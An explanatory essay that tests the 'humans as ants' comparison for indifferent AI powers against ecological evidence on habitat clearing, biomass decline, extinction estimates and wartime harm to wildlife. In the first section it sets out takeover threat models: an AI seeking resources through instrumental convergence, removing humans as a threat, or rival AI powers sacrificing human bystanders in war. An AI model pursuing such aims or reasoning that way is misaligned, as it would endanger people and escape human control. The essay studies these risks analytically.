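# How people treat wildlife in war and industry, and what it suggests about indifferent AI powers

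## The comparison between humans and ants, and what it is meant to show

People who warn about advanced AI often compare humanity's future to the present situation of wild animals. They have in mind what might be called an AI power, meaning an AI system, or a faction run by AI systems, that is strong enough to use land, industry and weapons without human consent. They say such a power could treat people the way people treat ants, without hating them but also without considering them when they are in the way.

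Arguments about future AI rarely have much evidence to draw on, but this one has evidence for the animal side of its comparison. Ecologists have spent decades counting wildlife in places where people cleared land, fought wars, or left.

### Where the comparison comes from

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the comparison in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit. A teacher of AI, whose classes always came around to what he called "The Terminator Conversation", asked how Hawking would explain his beliefs to students who thought he feared evil machines. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresented the matter. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, in the answer that Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He gave the example of someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill on the reservoir site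 despite having nothing against ants. He asked that humanity not end up in the ants' position. The forum's moderators collected the questions on July 27, according to the archived *Science AMA Series*. The answers appeared on October 8, and CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) reported the anthill remark the same day.

In the documentary *iHuman* (2019), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, said that humans love animals but still build a road between two cities when they want one: "we are not asking the animals for permission." He thought that AI systems acting on their own behalf would, by default, have the same relationship to people. The published transcript does not label its speakers, but *iHuman – the shape of things to come?* (Business Doc Europe, 2019), a report on the film's premiere, attributes the sentence leading into the remark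 to Sutskever. The remark reached a wider audience in November 2023, when The Guardian released a short film of Sutskever's thoughts on AI.

The oldest and bleakest of these remarks comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The line appears in a draft book chapter dated August 31, 2006, but the wording may be a few months older, because Yudkowsky had sent a draft to several mailing lists on June 4 in an email headed *Two draft papers*. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

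Yudkowsky was imagining something far more drastic than a dam. The AI in that passage has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It would use humans themselves as building material, while the ants in Hawking's example lose the ground under their nest.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the anthill, the highway and the atoms is much the same:

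1. A stronger party has aims of its own.
2. The welfare of a weaker party has no weight in those aims.
3. Pursuing the aims uses something that the weaker party needs, such as land, water or energy.
4. So the weaker party comes to harm, though nobody wished it any.

Applied to the future, steps 1 and 2 are claims about AI, so studying ants or elk can't settle them. Yudkowsky supports step 2 with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), responding to a list of Yudkowsky's claims, readily accepted part of this, agreeing that AIs are not "automatically nice". But a party that is far from nice can still give some weight to the weaker one's interests.

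An exchange between two AI safety researchers shows how much it matters whether an AI has some concern for humans or none. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares explained why an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them. Paul Christiano replied in the comments, where he roughly guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. If so, a very faint preference either way would be enough to decide whether people survive. Soares had already written that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning its aims with human ones. That dispute is about how AI minds form their preferences, and evidence about how people treat wildlife can't settle it.

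Step 3 is different because there is a general reason to believe it, which also came up in Hawking's session. A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection built them that way, and that a machine wouldn't necessarily do the same. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals at all. He then cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI will probably seek to survive and gain more resources, because both will make it more likely to achieve whatever goals it has. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It is a reason to expect that an AI power would want more land and energy, but it doesn't establish how much would remain for anyone else.

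That is a question of fact, and the long history of how people have treated other species offers some evidence. It can show how often a stronger party's projects take what a weaker one lives on, how much they take, and whether the loss ends in decline (a fall in numbers), collapse (the near-total loss of a population), or extinction (the death of the last member of the species). The word "harm" in step 4 covers all three outcomes, which are easy to confuse. In Hawking's example, the reservoir drowns a colony, but ants as a whole remain very numerous.

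To get from harm to extinction, step 3 has to hold nearly everywhere at once. Soares argues that it would for a sufficiently capable AI. Living things contain energy, and an indifferent AI could harvest both them and the sun, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. If the AI left the biosphere alone but enclosed the sun, the Earth would freeze. In *iHuman*, Sutskever describes something closer to ordinary industry, though hardly milder. He thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centers would cover the entire surface of the planet. People have never used the Earth so completely, so the wildlife record is evidence only about the partial case, in which the stronger party takes a great deal and leaves the rest.

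That record is hard to interpret because humans are a poor example of an indifferent party. Some of them care about animals and act on it. When a species survives near people, it may be because nobody needed its habitat or because somebody wanted it to live. If a species survived near an AI power that fits step 2, only the first reason could apply.

### Indifference and hostility

Indifference means giving no weight to another being's welfare, for or against, when deciding what to do. Sutskever's road builders may be very fond of animals, but they are still indifferent in this sense if their fondness doesn't affect which route they choose.

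Hostility means harming another being on purpose because it is hated or is seen as a threat or rival. It does not require anger. A farmer who poisons rats to protect his grain is hostile to them, even if he feels nothing about them and gives their suffering no weight. So a party can be indifferent to a creature's welfare and still act with hostility toward it. Whether an observer sees the indifference or the hostility may depend only on whether the creature has become a nuisance.

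Some well-known criticism of AI warnings is aimed at the idea that AI would be hostile. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He argues that natural selection produced the urge to dominate in one species of primate, and that intelligent systems need not have it. This seems right as a complaint about films with robot conquerors, but it does not apply to the engineer with the reservoir, who has no urge to dominate ants.

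### Four ways to matter to a stronger party

An indifferent power gives no weight to a weaker being's welfare, but the being can still matter for other reasons. The being may be in the way, useful, or a threat, or it may be ignored.

In Hawking's example, the ants die because they live on land that is flooded for a reservoir, not because anyone wants anything from them.

People bred and fed horses in great numbers while they needed them for work, but as Soares points out, the horse population fell dramatically once there were automobiles. He suspects the same would happen to cattle if laboratories learned to grow good meat. Usefulness protects a population only until the stronger party finds a better source of what it provides. Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes a worse kind of usefulness, in which the stronger party wants only the material the creature is made of. Soares makes this connection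 himself when he writes that one big reason people have not taken cows apart for their components is that they can't yet build anything more useful out of them.

Wolves threatened livestock and sometimes people. Yudkowsky uses them, along with lions, to show how intelligence can win a contest. Humans could not match their claws and teeth, so they invented a different way to compete and won.

The engineers ignore the ants on the hillside above the waterline, and these ants carry on as before unless someone later raises the dam.

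The ant remark covers only the first of these relations and the last. An ant colony has almost nothing to offer a hydroelectric company and no means of stopping it, so it can only be in the way or be ignored. Humans may not be so insignificant to an AI power. Soares argues that they would be a threat, because a species that has just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build a second that could seriously rival the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to remove people than to watch them all forever. Humans, unlike ants, can also talk and trade. Trade might win them protection, but an AI that saw them as a threat might kill them when it would otherwise have ignored them.

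Many horses remain long after most of their work disappeared, and Soares explains this by saying that some people like having them around. Liking is not one of the four relations, and it gives the animal's existence a value of its own in somebody's decisions, which step 2 rules out.

### Why war between AI powers raises the question

Most versions of the comparison cast a single AI as the dam builder. But there might be several AI powers, and they might fight. Humans could then be bystanders, meaning beings that can be harmed by a conflict or project they are not a party to, as deer are when armies shell a forest.

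Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because delay matters much more to an AI that has rivals. An AI with no rivals can go slowly. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable while it builds up its industry might delay it by something like a month, which would barely reduce what it could eventually use of the rest of the universe. If it has a rival of similar strength, being a few days faster still adds almost nothing to the total that all the AI powers together can eventually use, but it may decide which of them gets most of it. A combatant then can't easily leave land, power stations and a tolerable climate to people. Even if the AI powers care about humans as much as before, a weak preference for sparing them that would have been enough in peacetime may not be enough in war, when sparing them is a greater disadvantage.

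Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. So the two disagree mainly about whether there would be much of a war, rather than how bystanders would fare in one. Sutskever also brought up rivalry before such systems exist, saying that teams racing to build the first one will have less time to make sure it cares deeply about humans. Such a race makes step 2 more likely to be true, and a war between finished systems would make the effects of step 3 more severe.

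Human wars give some evidence about the second effect, since animals take no side in them. The evidence is mixed, because armies destroy habitat but also keep other people out of it.

### What an analogy can and cannot do

One good case is enough to show that something is possible. If people have wiped out a species they never meant to harm, then harm on that scale can happen without malice, and expecting machines not to hate us is not by itself a reason to feel safe. Cases also suggest mechanisms that someone thinking only about computers might miss. The horse population, for example, did well for centuries because horses were useful, then shrank because of an invention that had nothing to do with horses.

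Examples of how people treat animals don't establish how probable an AI catastrophe is. Yudkowsky noted in 2006 that there are no actuarial statistics for such a catastrophe, as there are for asteroid strikes. In every animal example the stronger party is *Homo sapiens*, with its particular appetites and its occasional fondness for large mammals. AI systems could be very unlike humans, and unlike one another. Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He called comparisons between species the nearest analogy available, but added that they don't lend themselves to detailed stories.

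The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of animal. Ants lose a nest here and there but thrive overall, while wolves suffered a long campaign of extermination. Soares and Christiano disagreed even though they considered the same examples of cows and horses. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%, and complained that Soares had not explained why it should be even that high rather than 1%. Their differences came from views about AI preferences and how much would be lost through delay, which more data about livestock would not have changed. Enough fieldwork could show what fraction of anthills a typical reservoir drowns, but not how often an AI power would want a reservoir or how big it would be.

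## Clearing land for farms, roads and dams

Hawking's engineers destroy the anthill through what ecologists call habitat conversion, which means turning land that supports wild species into farms, towns, roads, mines or reservoirs. A farmer can plow up a prairie without having any opinion about the ground squirrels living there, and most people who buy the wheat have never thought about them. This is the most indifferent of the things people do to animals on a large scale, since hunters want the animal and soldiers are trying to hurt somebody.

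People have significantly altered about 75% of the world's land environments, mainly through farming, the spread of cities and new infrastructure, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, the plan for a large research review.

### What happens to the animals

Clearing land kills some animals immediately, because nestlings, hibernating snakes and most insects can't escape a bulldozer or a rising reservoir. Deer and adult birds usually can, but they rarely find empty land to move to. A neighboring forest often already has about as many deer as it can feed. It may hold more for a season or two, but then either the newcomers or the residents they push out starve or fail to breed, and the population falls back to what the remaining land can support.

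If a species lives evenly spread across a forest, clearing half the forest eventually removes about half its members, including some that never lived on the cleared half. This is only a rough rule. Farmers tend to want the most fertile and best-watered ground, which often holds the most animals, and in that case the population shrinks faster than the forest. Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* that many protected areas lie on land that is less valuable for farming or building. Numbers can fall less than the rule predicts when animals find plenty to eat in fields and gardens.

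Clearing also tends to break up the habitat it leaves. A road goes in, farms follow it, and one large forest becomes a few dozen small ones. A patch that can hold only twenty animals of some species may lose them all to a dry summer, a disease or a few years with few births. In an unbroken forest, animals from elsewhere would replace them, but few will cross several miles of soybeans. Species that survived the clearing but no longer have enough habitat to last therefore go on disappearing from the patch for decades. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt.

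*Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, describes how clearing and fragmenting forests opens them up to poachers. An animal that was only in the way when a road was built can then become useful to poachers who drive down it.

### Being in the way compared with being useful

In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, ranked the direct causes of damage to nature worldwide. The International Environment Forum lists them, from most to least harmful, as changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change, pollution and invasive species. According to the European Commission's summary of the assessment, land-use change had done the most harm on land and in fresh water since 1970.

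Some of the researchers involved later published the statistics behind a ranking of this kind in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022). They started from 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes with each other. This matters because scientists study climate change far more often than, say, pollution, so a ranking based on the number of papers would favor the causes studied most. The team then compared the causes in pairs and worked out which ones usually did more damage.

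Land and sea use again ranked first and exploitation second, but the difference between them was far from statistically significant. These categories roughly match two of the four relations from the previous section. Land use change is mostly the expansion and intensification of farming, which harms animals that are in the way. Exploitation is mainly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, which harm species that people want. On this evidence, being useful to humans has been about as dangerous in recent decades as being in their way.

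Despite the overall tie, the ranking differed between land and sea. On land, land-use change was significantly ahead. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second. The order of the top two causes also flipped in Africa and the Americas, although the differences between regions could be due to chance. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking.

The result is an imperfect comparison of harm from indifference with harm from use. Logging counts as exploitation, but loggers have no use for the woodpecker whose tree they cut down. Jaureguiberry and colleagues also suspect that the data on species populations somewhat overstate the harm from exploitation, because researchers track exploited species more closely. More recent work hasn't changed the ranking much. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, a review of chemical pollution,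 agrees on the top two causes but says that pollution is very hard to measure and probably does more damage than the rankings suggest. *LIFE*, which introduces a method for mapping the effects of land clearing on extinctions, predicts that land-use change will remain the largest single threat for at least the next few decades.

### What the weight of the world's mammals shows

The best-known figures on the decline of wildlife come from a group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel that has estimated the total weight of all the mammals on Earth. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gathers population estimates for 392 land species and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. It estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, with a plausible range of 13 to 38 million, which is about as much as domestic dogs.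 Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and livestock about 630 million.

Santini and colleagues disputed the low figure for land. They used local measurements of population density to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies populations far larger than specialists on those species believe exist, and that only ten species make up about 85% of the total. Even if the higher figure were right, cattle would outweigh those wild animals several times over.

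The group has since extended its estimates back to 1850. Over that period, the total mass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The mass of humans and their domesticated mammals has grown to about 1.1 billion tonnes.

Most of that 70% fall happened at sea, so it is a poor measure of what indifference does. The total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial whaling. Land mammals fell from about 50 million to 20 million, as Pinnock (2025) reports in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*. So about three-quarters of the lost weight came from animals that people killed for oil and meat without converting their habitat.

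Much of the loss on land may have had a similar cause. In 1850 Africa's elephants alone weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do now, which would be about 20 million tonnes. Today all elephants, African and Asian, make up about 8% of the total, or less than 2 million tonnes. On those figures, elephants account for more than half of the decline on land. They lost much of their range to farms, but ivory hunters also killed enormous numbers of them, and we can't tell from total weight how much of the decline each caused.

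Pinnock notes that the historical figures rely on past population estimates for only 37 large land species, and that the researchers assumed the weight of small mammals had stayed constant. The true decline may therefore be larger, and the figures can't show whether small mammals fared better than large ones.

The total weight of cattle has roughly quadrupled since 1850, to about 420 million tonnes, which is some twenty times the weight of all wild land mammals. Cattle and their feed occupy land that once supported other species, though the owners of that land had nothing against those species.

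### How many species disappear when habitat shrinks

A loss of weight, or of individuals, is different from a loss of species. Greenspoon and colleagues mention that the list of known living mammal species has been getting longer, because taxonomists keep splitting old species into new ones, even while populations fall. To estimate how many species will eventually vanish when people clear land, ecologists have usually relied on an old regularity called the species–area relation. Larger areas contain more species, and the number tends to follow the formula

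S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the region and the kind of organism, and z describes how steeply the number of species rises with area. If clearing reduces the habitat from A₀ to A₁, then c cancels out, and the fraction of species that remains is (A₁/A₀)^z.

Researchers have often used a z of about 0.25, which makes the fraction of species that remains the fourth root of the fraction of habitat that remains. If half the habitat remains, 0.5^0.25, or about 84%, of the species remain, so the region loses about 16%. If a tenth of the habitat remains, it loses about 44% of its species, and if a hundredth remains, it loses about 68%.

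By this formula, people would have to clear about 94% of a habitat to lose half its species. With 99% cleared, almost a third of the original species would still be living on the last 1%, and clearing that too would wipe out all those that live nowhere else. This is why it matters so much whether a stronger party takes everything or leaves a little.

#### The dispute over the formula

Extinction estimates from this method are almost always much higher than the number of extinctions observed. The usual explanation was extinction debt, the idea that the missing extinctions would happen later.

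The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell thought most of the debt was an error in the method. In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), they pointed out that it almost always takes much more land to eliminate a species than to find it. A birdwatcher who starts in Ohio and searches outward will soon see a songbird that lives all over the eastern United States. A developer who starts in the same place and clears outward will have to clear the entire eastern United States to eliminate it. The species–area curve measures how much land it takes to find the first individual of a species, but running it backward to predict extinctions treats that as the area that must be cleared to remove the last one.

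Using data from large forest plots and the ranges of American songbirds, He and Hubbell found that the standard method could overestimate extinctions by more than 160%. They proposed counting only the species that live nowhere outside the cleared area. They still regarded extinction from habitat loss as a real and growing threat, and warned against complacency.

Other ecologists objected quickly. Brooks, Brook and colleagues, in *Extinctions* (2011), complained that He and Hubbell had not tested their claim against real data on global extinctions or threatened species, and had dealt with only a small part of the problem. Thomas and Williamson, in *Extinction and climate change* (2012), argued that He and Hubbell's data were unsuitable for calculating extinction risk. A third group said that the result depends on the pattern in which people clear the land. In *He and Hubbell reply* (2012),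 He and Hubbell rejected the point about clearing patterns but agreed that species also die out for reasons other than habitat loss. They went further in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships* (2013), saying that nobody should use the backward method in practice until ecologists had a better theory.

In *Species–area relationships and extinctions caused by habitat loss and fragmentation*, Rybicki and Hanski (2013) simulated large numbers of species in varied landscapes over time. They found that He and Hubbell's count was right for the species that disappear at the moment of clearing, but many others survived the clearing in populations too small to last and went extinct soon afterward. A slope of about 0.1 or a little less approximated the short-term losses well, and the traditional slope of about 0.25 predicted the long-term ones.

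| Habitat cleared | Individuals lost, if evenly spread | Species lost in the short term (z = 0.1) | Species lost in the long run (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 68% |

The bottom rows probably underestimate extinction. Rybicki and Hanski found that all existing versions of the curve do so when less than about 20% of a landscape's habitat remains, in scattered fragments. *Species-fragmented area relationship* (2013) attributes this to the formula's assumption that the remaining habitat is one continuous block, which people seldom leave. In the simulations, clustered fragments kept more species than randomly scattered ones.

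He and Hubbell seem to have been right about how many species are lost as soon as land is cleared, and wrong to think this ruled out an extinction debt, in which more species die out later. However, the evidence for the long-run slope comes partly from a computer simulation, and real forests have hunters, diseases and regrowth. Fattorini, Ulrich and Matthews (2021) concluded in a review that no method based on area alone is likely to predict extinctions perfectly. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

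In every row, the loss of individuals is larger than the loss of species, usually by a wide margin. A species that has lost 99% of its members still counts as one species. The formula also predicts only how many species will go extinct, so it is of limited help to anyone concerned about a particular one.

### Extinctions on record

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, counts roughly 900 species that have died out since 1500. That is certainly an undercount, because biologists have never described most insect species and can't notice when an undescribed one disappears. IPBES estimates that far more, about a million animal and plant species, now face extinction.

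Invasive species are a more common cause of the extinctions on the list than habitat conversion. Many of the animals lost lived on islands, and a later IPBES assessment (2023) found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, alone or with other causes. Sailors who brought rats to an island where birds nested on the ground had nothing against the birds, and in many cases they sailed away and never learned what the rats did. This is also indifference, but here careless travel was enough to do the harm, without any construction project.

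A case from Tanzania closely resembles Hawking's example. In 1996 biologists discovered a small golden toad that lived only in the mist of some waterfalls in the Kihansi Gorge. In 2000 a hydroelectric dam upstream began diverting most of the river, which removed most of the mist. Conservationists set up sprinklers, which helped for a while, but the toads died off in 2003, probably in part because of a fungal disease. The IUCN declared the species extinct in the wild in 2009. It still exists because zoos in the United States had taken in several hundred toads when the mist began to disappear.

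The toads lived in a single gorge, so a power company that wanted only the water from one river could destroy the species' entire wild range while using very little of the planet. Local damage can easily drive a species with such a small range to extinction.

### "We have not killed all the ants"

People who doubt warnings about AI often point out that ants are doing fine. Humans kill ants in kitchens and on building sites but otherwise leave them alone, so a species can apparently survive the indifference of a much stronger party.

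Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined 489 studies that sampled ground-dwelling ants from leaf litter or with pitfall traps. They extrapolated from those samples to all ants, including those in trees, and estimated that about 20 quadrillion are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for every person. The carbon in their bodies weighs more than the carbon in all wild birds and mammals combined. Ants are therefore a counterexample to the claim that indifference from a stronger species always ends in extinction.

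The estimate isn't quite enough to support the warnings, however, because it is a single snapshot. Nobody counted the world's ants in 1850, so 20 quadrillion could be most of the original number or half of it. The estimate also covers more than 15,000 species, some with very small ranges, and a few abundant ones could keep the total high while others vanished.

Longer records of insects are less reassuring. Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020) pooled 166 long-term surveys from 1,676 sites, mostly in Europe and North America. Land insects had declined by about 9% per decade on average, or about a quarter over thirty years. Freshwater insects had increased by about 11% per decade, possibly because rivers had become cleaner. Trends varied widely between places. These insects are far from extinction, but human activity does affect them, and in rivers it may have harmed them and then stopped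 doing so.

Human restraint has little to do with why ants persist. A colony fits under a paving stone. A wood too small to feed one wolf can support so many ants that a bad year won't kill them all. A queen can lay thousands of eggs, so survivors soon repopulate the area after a disaster. Many species also live across whole continents, and by He and Hubbell's reasoning, people would have to clear nearly all of that range to wipe them out.

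Large mammals are in the opposite position because they breed slowly and need a lot of space, as Kudrenko and colleagues explain. Specialists, which depend on a particular food or type of habitat, are at greater risk than generalists. In the Caatinga, a region of dry forest in Brazil, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the medium-sized and large mammals found today at 73 sites with those that should live there according to models of their historical ranges. The combined body mass of the species present at each site had fallen by 77% on average, because the big species were the ones most often missing. Of 51 species, 37 had disappeared from more than half of their former area. People also hunt large mammals more, so clearing alone may not explain the pattern.

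Some large animals also do well around people. About 45 million white-tailed deer now live in the Americas, and in North America the species has recovered to roughly its numbers before European colonization. It eats many kinds of plants, tolerates suburbs, and has probably benefited from the decline of wolves. An animal can do very well when a stronger party ignores it but removes its enemies.

### Which of these animals humans resemble

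Humans share the traits that put large mammals in danger. They are heavy, usually have one child at a time, and take well over a decade to grow up. At 2% a year, close to the fastest rate the world's population has ever reached, a human population needs more than a century to grow tenfold. Mice and ants can recover from a catastrophe much faster, so people would cope worse with repeated losses.

But humans live in deserts, on Arctic coasts, in rainforests and on remote islands, and they eat almost anything. This adaptability protects them, as it protects ants and deer. They don't all depend on one place, as wild Kihansi spray toads depended on the Kihansi Gorge. A party that took even most of the land would still leave people somewhere, unless it also changed the air or the climate for everyone or set out to find them.

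The African elephant may be a better comparison than the ant. It breeds very slowly and once lived across most of a continent. This wide range helped the species survive but did much less for individual elephants, whose combined weight has fallen by around 90% since 1850, if the estimates are right. Because people also hunted elephants, the comparison doesn't fully fit a purely indifferent power, although an AI power might have its own reasons to do more than build around people.

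Even the wide human range is somewhat misleading. A small group can live almost anywhere, but billions of people depend on farmland, which is converted habitat and could be converted again. The world probably had fewer than 5 million people when hunter-gatherers were spreading across the continents and helping to wipe out mammoths and other giant mammals, according to Our World in Data, a research publication on global trends. People already lived on nearly every continent, but hunting and gathering supported fewer of them worldwide than live in a single large city today.

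## Damage done by weapons and armies

A farmer who clears a forest wants to keep using the land, but an army may ruin land that it has no plans for. The animals living there are bystanders to the fighting. Soldiers may strip a forest because an enemy is hiding in it, or release oil or water that other people had stored for peaceful purposes. Even when they destroy very little, their convoys, fires and gunfire disturb the animals nearby.

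### Herbicides in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the US military set out to destroy the forests and swamps that guerrillas used as cover. According to the environmental scientist Pamela McElwee in SAPIENS's *What Vietnam’s Scarred Lands Reveal About Modern Warfare*, US planes sprayed at least 19 million gallons of herbicide over about 6.4 million acres of South Vietnam. That is around 15% of the country's land. The historian David Biggs, in *Environmental Legacies of the Vietnam War*, puts the volume at 21 million gallons and says it covered about a third of the forests. Armored bulldozers known as Rome plows cleared about 800,000 more acres, according to Westing (1983) in *The Environmental Aftermath of Warfare in Viet Nam*.

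The forest animals lost their habitat because it was useful to somebody's enemy. This could happen without anyone wanting the animals or even the land.

Vietnamese scientists later did a few small studies of the spraying's effects. In the A Lưới valley, 80% of the sprayed forest had not recovered by the early 1980s. Biologists found 24 bird species and five mammal species there, far fewer than in unsprayed forest. Other causes, such as hunting, may explain some of the missing species, and nobody had monitored the valley's wildlife regularly during the war.

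Agent Orange, the main herbicide, contained dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant, but Westing judged that the dioxin's effect on wildlife populations had been temporary at worst and probably negligible. He estimated the total at about 170 kilograms, half of which broke down within days. The amount that entered the soil and living things then halved about every three years. His judgment may understate the harm at places like the Biên Hoà airbase, where barrels leaked and dioxin still builds up in fish and ducks. Over most of the sprayed area, though, the loss of the trees probably hurt animals much more than the dioxin did.

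Sprayed forest may slowly grow back, but some of that loss lasted because of what people did with the land afterward. By 1970 the spraying had reached about half of South Vietnam's mangrove forest. Foresters at Cần Giờ, near Saigon, began replanting their mangroves by hand in 1978, and the forest came back over decades. Inland, tree-planting programs mostly used exotic species such as acacia. According to Biggs, the new government and later private companies took advantage of the wartime destruction to expand rubber growing. Rows of rubber trees now stand where there was old-growth forest, which can't grow back while the land is used as a plantation.

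### Oil in the Persian Gulf

In January 1991, Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait released crude oil into the Persian Gulf, causing by far the largest oil spill the world had seen. IUCN's *The 1991 Gulf War* (1994) puts it at 6 to 8 million barrels, and other estimates run to 11 million. More than 600 oil wells then burned. *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, by the ecologists Daskin and Pringle, describes how the pollution reached habitats hundreds of kilometers to the south and killed seabirds, fish and other marine animals.

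Twelve years after the 1991 oil spill, a team surveyed several thousand strips of shore along 850 km of the Saudi coast. Its report on the salt marshes, *Natural Recovery Of Salt Marshes From The 1991 Oil Spill*, notes that most of the oiled coast was remote and would probably get little or no cleanup. Salt marshes and muddy tidal flats had recovered least. Oil had sunk into the mud through crab burrows, and some burrows still held liquid oil more than 50 cm down.

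The spill's damage to sheltered mud lasted well over a decade, but other parts of the Gulf did better. Early predictions that all life on the shore would collapse proved wrong. Twenty-four years after the spill, in 2015, researchers took 30 samples from seabed that the slick had moderately polluted and looked for foraminifera, tiny single-celled organisms with shells. They found diverse communities everywhere except at two sites close to shore, and so detected little remaining damage offshore.

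When war broke out again in the region in 2026, Doug Weir of the Conflict and Environment Observatory said the wars of the 1980s and 1990s showed how exposed the Gulf's ecosystems are. He mentioned damaged oil facilities and attacks on ships (Al-Monitor, *War threatens Gulf's dugongs, turtles and birds*, 2026).

### The Kakhovka dam

On June 6, 2023, the Kakhovka Dam on Ukraine's Dnipro River gave way, and its reservoir, which had covered more than 2,100 square kilometers, drained over the next two weeks. Russian forces had held the dam since the first day of the full-scale invasion. *Destruction of the Kakhovka Reservoir* (Vasyliuk, Kolodezhna and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they blew it up from inside, though Russia blames Ukraine.

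In *Environmental effects of the Kakhovka Dam destruction by warfare in Ukraine*, Shumilova, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2025) estimated that the flood killed 20 to 30% of the mice and other rodents on the floodplain. They calculated how deep and fast the water was at each point and compared this with how well rodents swim to work out what share of the flooded area would have been deadly. The flood also came just after the fish had spawned, and most likely killed all of that year's young. Many of the paper's figures come from models and satellite images because fighting kept researchers away from much of the area.

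The reservoir lost about 80% of its living matter, an estimate based on how much of the bed dried out. Before the breach, it held 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of fish and at least 200,000 tonnes of mussels, snails and other invertebrates. Fresh, polluted water then spread over about 7,300 square kilometers of the Black Sea, where mussel populations fell by up to half in some places.

The reservoir's history makes these losses harder to judge, because the fish and mussels that died in 2023 lived where forest animals had lived before the dam. Soviet engineers built it in the 1950s to supply water and electricity, and the rising water drowned Velykyi Luh, the largest complex of floodplain forests and wetlands in Ukraine's steppe. The flooding resembled Hawking's example of an anthill in the path of a hydroelectric project, but on a much larger scale.

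The floodplain started to return almost at once. The receding water left willow and poplar seeds behind, and cracks in the drying mud trapped them where the soil was still wet. By mid-August 2023, plants covered 18% of the new floodplain. Wild pigs and members of the dog family had moved in by the following spring. Shumilova and colleagues expect the area to recover about 80% of the way to an undammed ecosystem within five years.

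Vasyliuk and colleagues favor letting the forest return, and acknowledge that this makes their view of the disaster somewhat subjective. Shumilova and colleagues are more worried, because the exposed bed contains about 83,000 tonnes of lead, cadmium and nickel from decades of industry. Less than 1% of this probably washed out when the reservoir drained, so later floods could carry much more into the river and its food webs. Still, the dam kept the forest away for 67 years and would have continued to do so if nobody had destroyed it.

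### The occupation of the Chernobyl exclusion zone

Russian troops entered the Chernobyl exclusion zone on February 24, 2022, on their way toward Kyiv, and stayed for 36 days. Large mammals had spread through the zone during the decades when few people lived there. Svitlana Kudrenko and her colleagues already had camera traps in place to study lynx, and the cameras kept running.

Mines killed at least three Przewalski's horses, an endangered species, according to Doñana Biological Station's *The war in Ukraine alters the behavior of wildlife in Chernobyl* (2026). After the Russians withdrew, Ukrainian soldiers cleared mines so that researchers could recover data from 31 cameras. The researchers published their results in *Science* in 2026, in what the station calls the first study to follow wildlife before, during and after a conflict. Earlier work on how animals react to military activity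 had relied on training exercises.

The cameras recorded from January 19 to May 6, 2022. The researchers compared these pictures with ones taken between January 19 and March 21 of the previous year by the same 31 cameras and 25 others, according to *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion*, a release on the German science news service idw. To score the intensity of the conflict on each day of 2022, they interviewed people who had been there, including staff of the nuclear plant, and rated events such as convoys, live firing, shelling and airstrikes from 0 to 10. They also accounted for rain and snow, nearby roads and settlements, and hot spots detected by satellites. It was too early in the year for natural forest fires, so people must have caused the fires.

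Wild animals often become more active at night to avoid people, so the team expected the occupation to strengthen this habit in the eleven species it studied. Red deer and foxes were instead less active at night than in the year before. Andreas Zedrosser, one of the researchers, suggests in Science Norway's *When the Russians invaded Chornobyl, the wildlife cameras were still running* that military activity made the deer restless, so they moved around more by day. But on the days with the most fires and explosions, red deer became more active at night again.

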